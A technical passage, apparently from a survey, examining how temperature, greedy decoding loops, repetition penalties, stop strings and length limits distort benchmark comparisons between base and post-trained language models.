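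At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, both 70-billion-parameter models had a branching factor of about 1.3 on this test, but a response with a low average can still contain some very open positions. If about a quarter of the positions in a response looked like the flat example and the rest were settled, the branching factor at these settings would be about 1.3. The variation between sampled answers suggests that the two models differ in how open their most open positions are, or in a similar way. With a single sampled answer, the standard deviation of accuracy was 27.8 points for the base model and 16.4 for the tuned one, although their average accuracies and branching factors were nearly the same. So post-training makes the answers more consistent even at a setting where it seems to add nothing to accuracy.

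### How much accuracy depends on temperature elsewhere

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested a second matched pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They varied temperature without using top-p, top-k or a repetition penalty. On the competition problems of MATH500, the base model's score rose from 39.0 with ordinary sampling to 63.1 at temperature 0.25, while the tuned model's rose from 73.1 to 75.4. The apparent benefit of post-training therefore shrank from 34 points to 12. According to Guo and colleagues, Karan and Du also used a temperature of 0.25 in their experiment, where a low temperature closed much of the gap to an RL-trained model.

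The effect was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lowering the temperature raised the base model's score from 28.6 to 31.4 and reduced the tuned model's from 35.9 to 35.1. Guessing among four options would score 25, so the base model had little accuracy to lose at the higher temperature. Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution, which sharpens whole responses, and found that this beat low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore a reasonable first check on how much of a reasoning gap comes from decoding, and it takes no extra compute.

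Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, concludes more broadly that instruction tuning is the main source of robustness to temperature. On 240 arithmetic problems, the base model OLMoE-7B fell from 5.8% with greedy decoding to 3.8% at temperature 1.0, while two tuned models barely changed. This evidence is weak because the drop amounts to about five problems, and the three models come from different families and differ greatly in size. The base model also almost never followed the instruction to answer with only a number, so its longer outputs had more chances for error. The result is consistent with those from the matched pairs but adds little support.

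Tuned models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose as temperature rises. La Rosa ran thirteen of them, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 without truncation. From the lowest temperature to the highest, six lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48.0, 38.0 and 10.0 at the three temperatures. In the six fragile models, more responses ran into the token limit or never stated an answer, but the share of wrong answers did not rise. Two published examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin with sensible reasoning, lose coherence partway through and end in unrelated words, as the tail calculation would suggest.

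The seven robust models are robust only up to some temperature. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 8 points by temperature 1.3 and 40 by 1.5, while Gemma-3-12B lost 3 points by 1.3 and 39 by 1.5. In the robust models that La Rosa tested with truncation, no truncation rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.3, every rule raised the accuracy of the fragile models.

La Rosa also compared two post-trained versions of the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta's version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and Hermes-3-8B, made with a different recipe, lost 19. Post-training can therefore greatly change temperature sensitivity. Without a measurement of the base model, it is unclear whether Meta's recipe made the model less robust than its base or just helped less than the Hermes recipe. The main test used only 50 MMLU-Pro questions, all about business, so the exact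 figures are uncertain. On a second set of questions from all 14 subjects, the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed similarly, from 44.7 to 1.3.

The effect of sampling also depends on the task. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1.0 in tuned models. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 58.5 to 31.8 on the programming problems of HumanEval, but raised it from 47.8 to 50.7 on a corrected subset of MMLU. Song and colleagues attribute the stability of scores on multiple-choice and short-answer tests to the narrow range of possible answers. A program, by contrast, can fail because of one wrong token.

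Temperature has almost no effect on factual recall in some newer models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four tuned models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, and both of its measures of recall changed by less than 0.8 points. It tested no base models, so we can't tell from this result whether post-training, size or the task accounts for the stability.

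A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models reason correctly about when to assume that missing information is false. Between temperatures 0 and 1, overall accuracy changed by less than a point in four models. But on a stricter measure focused on cases where that assumption switches, DeepSeek Pro lost 16.3 points and DeepSeek Flash lost 9.6.

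Developers choose default temperatures differently, so running each model at its default does not settle which temperature to use. La Rosa lists 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its tuned models. The best temperature also depends on how a researcher uses the samples. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) studies methods that combine several sampled answers and finds different optimal temperatures for base, instruction-tuned and task-specific models. It suggests that more specialised models can use higher temperatures before their output gets worse.

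When training has a small effect, the choice of temperature can reverse its sign. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies further training in which an already tuned model learns from its own outputs. For Qwen3-1.7B, this training appeared to raise the score by 1.35 points at temperature 0.6 and lower it by 1.45 points at 1.0. Raising the temperature increased the original model's score by 4.2 points, from 34.0 to 38.1, but the retrained model's by only 1.4. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the training lowered the score by more than 9 points at both temperatures.

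## Greedy decoding, loops and repetition penalties

Lowering the temperature usually helped the base models on exam questions, but it can ruin their open-ended text. At temperature 0, a base model continuing a news story often writes a few sensible sentences and then repeats one of them until it hits the length limit. Most chat models do this less, so a comparison that uses greedy decoding can lead readers to credit post-training for fluent writing that the base model could also produce under another setting.

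### Why greedy decoding loops

Holtzman and colleagues used the term "degeneration" for output that loops or is incoherent. In one of their examples, they gave GPT-2 Large a passage about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. The model wrote half a sentence and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Beam search had worked as intended, because the texts the model gives the highest probability are often repetitive. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it repeats, which held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including random ones.

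Greedy decoding can loop only if an earlier copy of a passage makes another copy more likely. The method is deterministic, but that alone would not cause a loop, because the context keeps changing. When a model generates the words "The crater is" for the second time, the preceding text is longer, so the most probable next token could be different.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books and random tokens), repeated each sentence 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, and the probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster and reached higher values for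 ordinary sentences than for random ones, because the effect is stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding produces.

Human writers almost never do this. Only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia articles repeated the one before, so the model did not learn to loop by copying looped text. Xu and colleagues suspect that when the last few words match an earlier passage, the model uses a learned shortcut and copies whatever came next.

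Sampling can escape a repetition loop that would trap greedy decoding. If a model is repeating a 12-token sentence and gives each token of the loop a probability of 95%, greedy decoding picks the loop token every time and never leaves. Sampling at temperature 1 has a $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, chance of producing one more copy and a 0.2% chance of producing ten more. At temperature 0.5, if the other 5% belongs to a single alternative, the loop token's probability rises to 99.7% and the chance of ten more copies to 72%. Escape also becomes less likely once repetition has raised the probability of the loop tokens. If it has reached 99%, even sampling at temperature 1 has a 30% chance of producing ten more copies.

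### How loops change the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of decoding methods on Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They scored open-ended text with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The other tests in the table, programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and school mathematics (GSM8K), are scored by the percentage solved. For top-p, Shi and colleagues chose the best value of p for each dataset.

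| Test | Base, greedy | Base, top-p | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikinews (MAUVE) | 40.1 | 95.2 | 58.3 | 76.8 |
| Wikitext (MAUVE) | 23.5 | 96.6 | 77.7 | 80.5 |
| Books (MAUVE) | 13.1 | 96.0 | 80.7 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| MBPP | 17.8 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 17.6 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 24.3 |

On Wikinews, the tuned model leads by 18 points under greedy decoding and trails by 18 under top-p. The sign flips on the other two text datasets too. On books, the tuned model goes from 68 points ahead to 4 behind. A paper that reported only greedy results would conclude that post-training greatly improved the model's writing, and one that reported only top-p results would conclude that it made the writing less human. (MAUVE favours the base model in one respect, since continuing a document is what a base model does. A score of 77 can mean that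 the chat model wrote a good text of a different kind.)

The base model's low greedy scores come from loops, not from determinism itself. Shi and colleagues read the outputs and found a great deal of repetition under greedy decoding and beam search. They then tried a deterministic method that penalizes continuations predicted by a simple phrase-counting model built from the text so far. With this method, the base model scored 98.4 on Wikinews, above its top-p score.

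On code and mathematics, the base model did better with deterministic methods. Greedy and top-p scores look close in the table, but other sampling methods did much worse. On GSM8K, the base model scored between 8.0 with the worst sampling method and 17.7 with the best deterministic one, while the tuned model scored between 22.1 and 28.8. No single decoding method is therefore fair to a base model across a mixed set of tests, since greedy decoding works well for it on mathematics but very badly on stories.

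*Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (Zhu, Hao et al., 2024) measured loops in Llama-2-7B by counting the share of four-token sequences in an output that duplicate another one in the same output. For continuations of Wikipedia articles, the share was 32.1% with greedy decoding and 1.3% with top-p. For stories written from a short prompt, it was 72.8% with greedy decoding and 3.3% with top-p, compared with 0.6% in human stories. Size does not prevent looping, because OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 base model also looped in the paper's example, restating where and when Barack Obama was born.

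### Why chat models usually loop less

Shi and colleagues offer three explanations for why the tuned model depends less on the decoding method. The first is its lower entropy, described earlier, which averaged 0.27 nats per token on GSM8K, compared with 1.05 for the base model. The second is that the tuned model repeats itself much less, even under greedy decoding. The third is that it writes in a more orderly way, with lists and explicit transitions, which may keep sampled responses on track.

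Low entropy explains why greedy decoding and sampling give similar results in the tuned model, but not why those results are good. If a low-entropy model's most probable text were a loop, the model would loop under sampling too, since sampling would seldom depart from the greedy output. Post-training must therefore also have changed which text is most probable.

The tuning data seem to account for much of this change. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three sets of instructions and answers, then measured the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output.

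| Tuning data | Repetition in the data | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction set | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca mixed with Wikipedia-based instructions | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia-based instructions only | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Fine-tuning on instructions cut repetition by two-thirds with one dataset and increased it with another, so the instruction format is not what stops the loops. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so the table alone does not prove that repetition in the data is the cause. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained GPT-2 models while randomly hiding repeated phrases from the model's attention, and the resulting models repeated themselves substantially less. Xu and colleagues instead trained their model on artificially looped text, with a penalty that taught it to lower the probability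 of each further copy. This also reduced looping, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

So a low loop rate under greedy decoding reflects a real but narrow change in a tuned model's behaviour. A modest amount of the right fine-tuning can produce this change, and it is weak evidence that the model writes better in other ways.

### Reasoning models loop too

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, observe that recent chat models largely don't need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding. Models trained to reason at length are the exception, so looping doesn't reliably indicate that a model is untuned.

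In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME competition problems, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled (trained to imitate a larger model's outputs), 76% of responses looped at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. Most of the ordinary instruction-tuned models they tested looped little.

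Students also looped far more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Written-out reasoning is full of backtracking and restatement, which may well encourage loops, but the training data can't fully explain this gap, because a student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

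They describe one way this can happen. Suppose that at one point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to imitate, but the correct step depends on details of the problem. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four other candidates, the best it can do in training is to split the 70% evenly, giving each candidate 14% and restating 30%. Under greedy decoding, the teacher then takes the correct step, while the student restates the fact. After a few restatements, the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured makes the loop even harder to leave.

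In one trace that fits this account, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairing letters and kept repeating the same statement about how the pairs form words. Pipis and colleagues gave the text from just before the final loop to QwQ-32B, which continued it with greedy decoding and made substantial progress.

Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, so the added randomness had not fixed the underlying errors. Loops were also more common on hard problems. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. A reasoning model's accuracy under greedy decoding therefore depends on both whether it can solve the problem and whether it gets stuck in a loop. Researchers who decode a base model and a reasoning model greedily to make the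 results reproducible may be measuring loops in both.

### What a repetition penalty does

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (2019) introduced it so that a program could stay close to greedy decoding without looping. The original version divides the logit of every used token by a number $\theta$, with about 1.2 as the recommended value. Dividing works only for positive logits. A logit of −10 divided by 1.2 becomes −8.3, which makes the token more probable. Most software now uses a corrected rule:

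$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ z_i \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The corrected rule lowers the token's logit unless it is exactly zero, but the size of the reduction depends on how far the logit is from zero. That distance has no meaning because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all of them changes no probability, so training does not push the logits toward any particular level.

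Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and only the first has already appeared in the text. The first token's logit is 3 higher than the second's, so before the penalty it has a probability of 95%, whatever the level of the logits. The table applies a penalty of $\theta = 1.2$ at four logit levels.

| Logits of the used and unused token | Used token's logit after the penalty | Used token's probability after the penalty |
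|---|---|---|
| 20 and 17 | 16.7 | 42% |
| 10 and 7 | 8.3 | 79% |
| 0 and −3 | 0 | 95% |
| −10 and −13 | −12 | 73% |

When the top two logits are 20 and 17, the penalty reverses their order, so greedy decoding picks the other token. At 10 and 7 the order stays the same, and at 0 and −3 the penalty has no effect. Models that behave identically without the penalty can therefore behave differently with it.

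*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) tested this on real models by running each one greedily from 200 Wikipedia openings, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs matched token for token. With $\theta = 1.3$, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model, including 92% for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These percentages overstate how often the penalty changes a single decision, because once two texts diverge, they stay different. In most of the models, though, the first difference typically came within ten tokens.

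Logit levels differ between real models. In GPT-2, 17% of the used tokens had positive logits, compared with 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Hollows did not report these levels for a base model and its own tuned version. Post-training could shift them, since nothing in its objective fixes them. The same $\theta$ would then penalize repetition more strongly in one model than in the other. A researcher can check for a shift by recording both models' logits.

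Even when their logits are at the same level, the same penalty affects the two models differently. In the flat and peaked distributions from the previous section, the base model's two most probable tokens had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, a gap of 0.29 in logits, and the tuned model's had 0.97 and 0.02, a gap of 3.9. If the top token has a logit of 20 in both models and has already appeared, $\theta = 1.2$ lowers its logit by 3.3, which changes the base model's greedy choice but not the tuned model's. At $\theta = 1.3$ the logit falls by 4.6, and both choices change.

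Hollows shows that applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits removes the dependence on the logits' overall level, because log-probabilities do not change when all the logits shift by the same amount. The rule then raises each used token's probability to the power $\theta$ before rescaling. However, this version widens the gap between the penalty's effects on flat and peaked distributions. For an unused runner-up to overtake a used top token, $\theta$ has to exceed the runner-up's log-probability divided by the top token's, which is 1.3 in the base example and 128 in the tuned one. Hugging Face's software library, which many researchers use to run open models, applies this version in beam search and the raw-logit version in greedy decoding and sampling, so the same penalty setting can have different effects depending on the decoding method.

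### Additive penalties

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead of dividing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined form used in OpenAI's interfaces:

$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha \cdot \text{count}(i) - \beta \cdot [\text{token } i \text{ has appeared}]$$

The frequency penalty $\alpha$ grows each time a token is used, while the presence penalty $\beta$ applies once, however often the token appears. With $\beta = 1$, the used token in the earlier example drops from 95% to 88% at all four levels. When Hollows repeated his test with a presence penalty of 1, none of the 40,000 tokens per model changed. This is an advantage when comparing two models, although the penalty still reverses small gaps more easily than large ones.

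The frequency penalty causes a separate problem in long outputs because it grows each time a token recurs. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the logit of a comma that has appeared 50 times falls by 15, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 3 million. Ginart and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with this setting at temperature 0. The penalty gradually suppressed common and necessary words, and the model ended up repeating one token until its penalty grew too large, then moving on to the next. If a tuned model writes responses three times as long as its base model's, it therefore faces a much heavier penalty by the end.

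### When the prompt counts as repetition

Descriptions of the multiplicative penalty differ on which tokens have "already appeared". *CTRL* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* count only generated tokens. Song and colleagues describe a penalty that also counts the prompt. The Hugging Face code that Hollows reproduces penalises every token in the sequence it receives, which includes the prompt for a model that continues one. By default, llama.cpp checks only the last 64 tokens. Two laboratories could therefore both report a repetition penalty of 1.2 but penalise quite different sets of tokens.

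Counting the prompt has a large effect with few-shot prompts, which include solved examples so that the model will repeat their format. The penalty discourages this repetition, and it can also bias the answer. Suppose a prompt shows reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", but its instructions and examples never use the word "neutral". For the next review, the model gives "positive" a logit of 12 and "neutral" a logit of 10.5, so it favours "positive" by 82% to 18%. With $\theta = 1.2$, the logit for "positive" falls to 10 because the word appears in the examples, while "neutral" stays at 10.5 and becomes the more likely answer, at 62%.

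Base models usually need such examples, while researchers often give tuned models only the question. Even if both runs use the same $\theta$, the penalty then applies from the start to hundreds of tokens in the base model's prompt and a few dozen in the tuned model's.

Many chat templates close every turn, including the user's, with the same marker. The model has to produce that marker to end its reply, but the marker is already in the prompt, so the repetition penalty lowers its logit from the first token. If the marker has a logit of 20 at the natural end of the reply and some unused word has 17, the first row of the earlier table applies, and under greedy decoding the model keeps writing. A base model that receives plain text has no turn marker in its prompt, so its end token keeps its full logit. The penalty can therefore lengthen the tuned model's responses without changing the base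 model's stopping behaviour. How often this happens depends on the template, the software and the gap between the two logits. It would be easy to measure by counting how many replies end normally with the penalty on and off.

### What penalties cost

Solutions to mathematics problems have to reuse numbers from the question. Song and colleagues varied the repetition penalty for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model did best on GSM8K at 0.9, a value that encourages reuse, and got worse as the penalty rose. The penalty barely affected MMLU. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges open-ended answers, a penalty of 1.2 helped slightly, perhaps because the judge preferred shorter answers. Song and colleagues recommend leaving the penalty off in most cases.

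*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) found that a repetition penalty also hurt a larger model, lowering Llama-3-70B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 92.1 to 88.4 and its MMLU score from 79.2 to 76.8. Neither study tested base models, for which the net effect is harder to predict. A penalty could stop a base model from looping on a mathematics problem, but it could also interfere when the model needs to copy a number.

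Repetition penalties harm structured text most. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for data in JSON, which requires repeated brackets, commas and quotation marks. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at $\theta = 1.1$ and 23% at 1.3. When the penalty covered only the last 64 tokens, as in llama.cpp, just 12% of outputs were valid at 1.3, because the most recent tokens in JSON are mostly the punctuation needed next.

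Repetition penalties also disrupt ordinary chat formatting, though more mildly. In a blind comparison by Weidmann and colleagues, some human raters remarked that a penalty of 1.15 had broken bulleted lists or lost the names of speakers. Lists and headings are among the most visible differences between a tuned model and its base, so applying a penalty to both could make their styles look more alike than they are.

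### Rules that target loops

These penalties all act on single tokens, and most reuse of a token is harmless. Two newer rules look for repeated sequences instead. The Lempel-Ziv penalty of Ginart and colleagues is based on file compression, which replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier copy. At each step, the rule compares the last 32 tokens with the 512 before them and lowers the logit of any token that would extend a match, because that token would take few bits to compress. They tested it on QwQ-32B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, using AIME and the science questions of GPQA. At low temperatures, up to about 4% of responses still looped with the best ordinary repetition penalty, but almost none did with the Lempel-Ziv penalty, and benchmark scores stayed about the same.

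The rule that Weidmann and colleagues tested, called DRY, finds the longest recent sequence that matches an earlier passage and penalises only the token that would continue the copy. For a match of $n$ tokens, with their settings, it subtracts

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

from that token's logit, provided that $n$ is at least 2. A two-token match costs 0.8, a five-token match 4.3 and a ten-token match about 70, which no realistic gap survives. Newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks interrupt a match, so formatting can repeat freely. When Weidmann and colleagues removed this exemption, the rule penalised a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps, compared with 1.2% before.

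In three tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, sampled at temperature 1, DRY cut the share of steps that extended a copied sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%, and the ordinary repetition penalty cut it to 8.3%. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, DRY left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 92.0. Temperature also affected copying. In the two smallest of the three tuned models, with no penalty, moving from temperature 1 to 0.7 with top-p 0.9 raised the same share from 10.6% to 13.6%.

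Both rules add to or subtract from logits, so the arbitrary level of a model's logits does not change their effect. They are therefore better candidates than the multiplicative penalty for comparisons that must use greedy decoding on open-ended text. But both teams tested only tuned models. A base model loops more often and gives its loops different probabilities, and it is still unknown whether these settings would stop the loops without distorting the rest of its text.

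## Stop criteria and output length

A response ends when the model produces its end token, when the program finds a stop string (a piece of text chosen in advance, such as "Question:"), or when the output reaches a length limit. A post-trained model usually produces the end token, but a base model often depends on the stop string or the length limit. The same stop rule can therefore greatly lower one model's score without affecting the other's.

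### How a model learns to end

In fine-tuning data, an end token follows every answer, but in pretraining data it appears only at the end of a document. Most documents that contain a question and its answer continue afterwards, for example with the next exam question or another forum reply. So when a base model gives the end token a low probability after an answer, it is often predicting correctly.

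Some base models learn even less about when to stop. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a base checkpoint that often answered correctly on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and then continued with irrelevant text. The paper attributes this to the model's continued pretraining, which never explicitly rewarded it for predicting the end token where a text should stop.

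Suppose a base model gives the end token a probability of 2% at every sentence boundary, and a tuned model gives it 95% once the answer is complete. In both cases, one other token has all the remaining probability.

| Setting | Base: chance of ending at a boundary | Base: average number of sentences | Tuned: chance of ending after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 2% | 50 | 95% |
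| T = 0.7 | 0.4% | about 260 | 98.5% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.04% | about 2,400 | 99.7% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0 | never ends | 100% |
| Greedy | 0 | never ends | 100% |

Low temperatures and truncation protect a base model from unlikely words that would derail its text, but they can also stop it from ending. Suppose the end-of-text token has a 2% probability at each boundary. If a single other token has the remaining 98%, sampling at T = 0.5 lowers the chance of ending to 0.04% per boundary. If ten tokens share the 98% equally, the chance falls only to 0.4%.

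### Decoding rules that can produce endless text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p can all produce endless text from a model whose texts end with probability 1 under plain sampling. In common architectures, the probability of the end token never falls below some small positive number $\xi$. Under plain sampling, the chance that a text is still going after $t$ tokens is therefore at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. This guarantee fails if a decoding rule excludes even one token at each step. To prove this, they constructed a network that always ranks the end token last, so such a rule never selects it.

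The theorem shows only that such models exist, so the researchers also tested trained ones. They fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages that each finished with an end token, then had it continue new passages using greedy decoding. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended. Training on endings doesn't guarantee them under greedy decoding, likely because a model that keeps repeating a sentence may never reach a point where the end token is the most probable choice.

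In smaller recurrent networks, plain sampling always ended within 1,500 tokens, while greedy decoding left up to 12% of texts unfinished. Top-k and top-p sampling left less than 0.2% unfinished. Welleck and colleagues suggest always keeping the end token among the candidates in top-k and top-p sampling. This guarantees that the text eventually ends, though it can still loop first.

### Run-on text and answers cut short

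When a prompt contains solved examples, a base model often answers the question and then invents another one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports this tendency, especially in base models, and uses stop strings to end the output after the first answer.

Base models can also stop too early. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) asked several of them to solve a student's practical problem. Llama-3.1-8B only added another question to the prompt, and Qwen3-8B-Base wrote a line introducing an approach but stopped before giving it. Coding prompts that ended with the closing mark of a code block often produced nothing, probably because that mark often ends a document in the training text. The researchers removed the marks to get real answers.

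A stop string that ends a base model's output at the right point can cut off a tuned model before it answers. Stopping at the first line break works well if the examples in the prompt have one-line answers, but a tuned model may write an introductory line and a blank line first. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) documents an extreme case on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test whose published code stops generation at a line break. The reasoning model Qwen3.6 produced a line break before any answer and scored 0.0%. Without that stop string, it scored 85.9% on the same questions.

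Stop strings can also distort comparisons among base models. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the company's public ranking of open models, reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, a test of questions about short passages. The test program ended each answer at the first full stop, so it cut 12.25 to 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Stronger models also copied the format of the examples in the prompt, giving the answer, leaving a blank line and beginning a new passage. Their output then continued to the first full stop in that passage.

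The DROP score, F1, combines the share of the output's words that are correct with the share of the reference answer's words that the output contains. In one example, the model correctly answered 10, then wrote a sentence about the 2011 census. The scorer reduced this to seven distinct words, one of them correct, which should give an F1 of 25 out of 100. The actual score was 0, because the scorer also failed to parse a number followed by a line break.

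Hugging Face then cut the saved outputs at the first line break and scored them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests. However, rescoring could not restore the missing decimals, and correct results would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

GSM8K, the school mathematics test, had a similar problem on the same leaderboard. A user of Hugging Face's site reported that the program cut solutions at the first colon. In the user's example, the model wrote that it would add three typing speeds and divide by 3, then put a colon before the calculation, so the program discarded the calculation and the correct answer. Hugging Face replied that the colon was part of the original design of the EleutherAI evaluation harness, a widely used test program that the leaderboard had adopted to keep results reproducible.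 Those reproducible scores could still depend on whether a model used a colon before giving its answer.

A length limit penalises whichever model writes more. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each solve 70% of a set of problems when allowed to finish, but 5% of the base model's solutions and 40% of the tuned model's exceed 512 tokens. If length is unrelated to correctness, a 512-token limit lowers their scores to 66.5% and 42%. A limit of tens of thousands of tokens avoids this but lets the base model generate far more text when it fails to stop.

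### How length affects the measures

Many measures of diversity and repetition change with output length even if the model writes the same way. One common measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words or tokens) by the total number. If a program draws words at random from a list of 1,000, about 95% of the first 100 words are distinct, compared with 63% of the first 1,000 and 10% of the first 10,000. A model that writes longer responses therefore appears to have a less varied vocabulary.

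Karouzos and colleagues use a version that adjusts for length in their study of Olmo 3. It divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from uniform random draws:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct n-grams, $C$ the total number and $V$ the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The final score averages this ratio over sequences of one to five tokens. The adjustment is small for outputs of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 16 stories of 900 tokens each, $C$ is about 14,400 and the denominator about 13,400, so the score is 7% higher than the unadjusted one. Real text reuses common words far more than uniform draws do, so the adjustment leaves much of the score's dependence on length.

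Loop counts rise with length because a longer response has more chances to start a loop and more room to reach the threshold for counting one. Under Pipis and colleagues' rule, a 30-token sentence has to repeat for 600 tokens before it counts as a loop, so a 512-token limit would hide every such loop.

Longer responses also have a lower average branching factor. If a model's entropy averages 1.5 nats per token over the first 50 tokens and 0.5 nats after that, its branching factor is 2.7 for a 100-token response and 1.8 for a 500-token one.

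Karouzos and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain their diversity results. But they checked this by comparing tasks, using each task's output length and diversity averaged over all 13 models. This can show that tasks with longer outputs don't consistently have more diverse ones, but it can't show whether the base model's outputs were longer than the tuned models' on the same task.

### Why did the Olmo 3 base model score 1.6% on HumanEval?

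In HumanEval, a model completes a Python function from its first lines and a description of what it should do, and the completed function is then tested. In MBPP, the model solves small Python tasks described in words. Karouzos and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 1.6% of HumanEval and 23.9% of MBPP. In the Olmo 3 report, Ettinger and colleagues give 49.1% and 43.6% for the same model. The model can clearly solve many HumanEval problems, so differences in the evaluations must explain most of the gap. Karouzos and colleagues don't report their stop strings or the base model's prompt format, so what follows is inference from their published numbers.

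Sampling settings are an unlikely cause. Both teams used a temperature of 0.6. Ettinger and colleagues used a top-p of 0.6, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.95, which allows more low-probability tokens, but the higher top-p should have lowered MBPP scores about as much.

Failure to stop could greatly lower a model's score on code tests, because a single line of ordinary prose after a correct function can make the whole file invalid Python. Code evaluations often guard against this. The baseline in *Babbling Suppression* (2026), for example, allows up to 1,000 tokens but tests only the generated function. The Olmo 3 study set a limit of 32,768 tokens, but the base model can't have reached it often on HumanEval. The average output across the 13 models was 211 words, so the base model averaged at most about 2,700 words, and that assumes the other 12 wrote nothing. It may still have written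 a few hundred extra words, which would be enough to break the code.

The strongest evidence points to answer extraction, the step that picks the code to test out of the output. Other tables in the same paper put the base model's HumanEval accuracy at 18%, although both figures should be the average share of correct outputs. For the RL-Zero model trained on general tasks, the two figures are 2.5% and about 33%. For the final Instruct model, they agree at 81%. The simplest explanation is that two scoring procedures handled the tuned model's tidy answers in the same way but disagreed about the untidy ones. (The tables could also come from separate runs, but then the tuned models' close agreement would have to be a feature of those models alone.)

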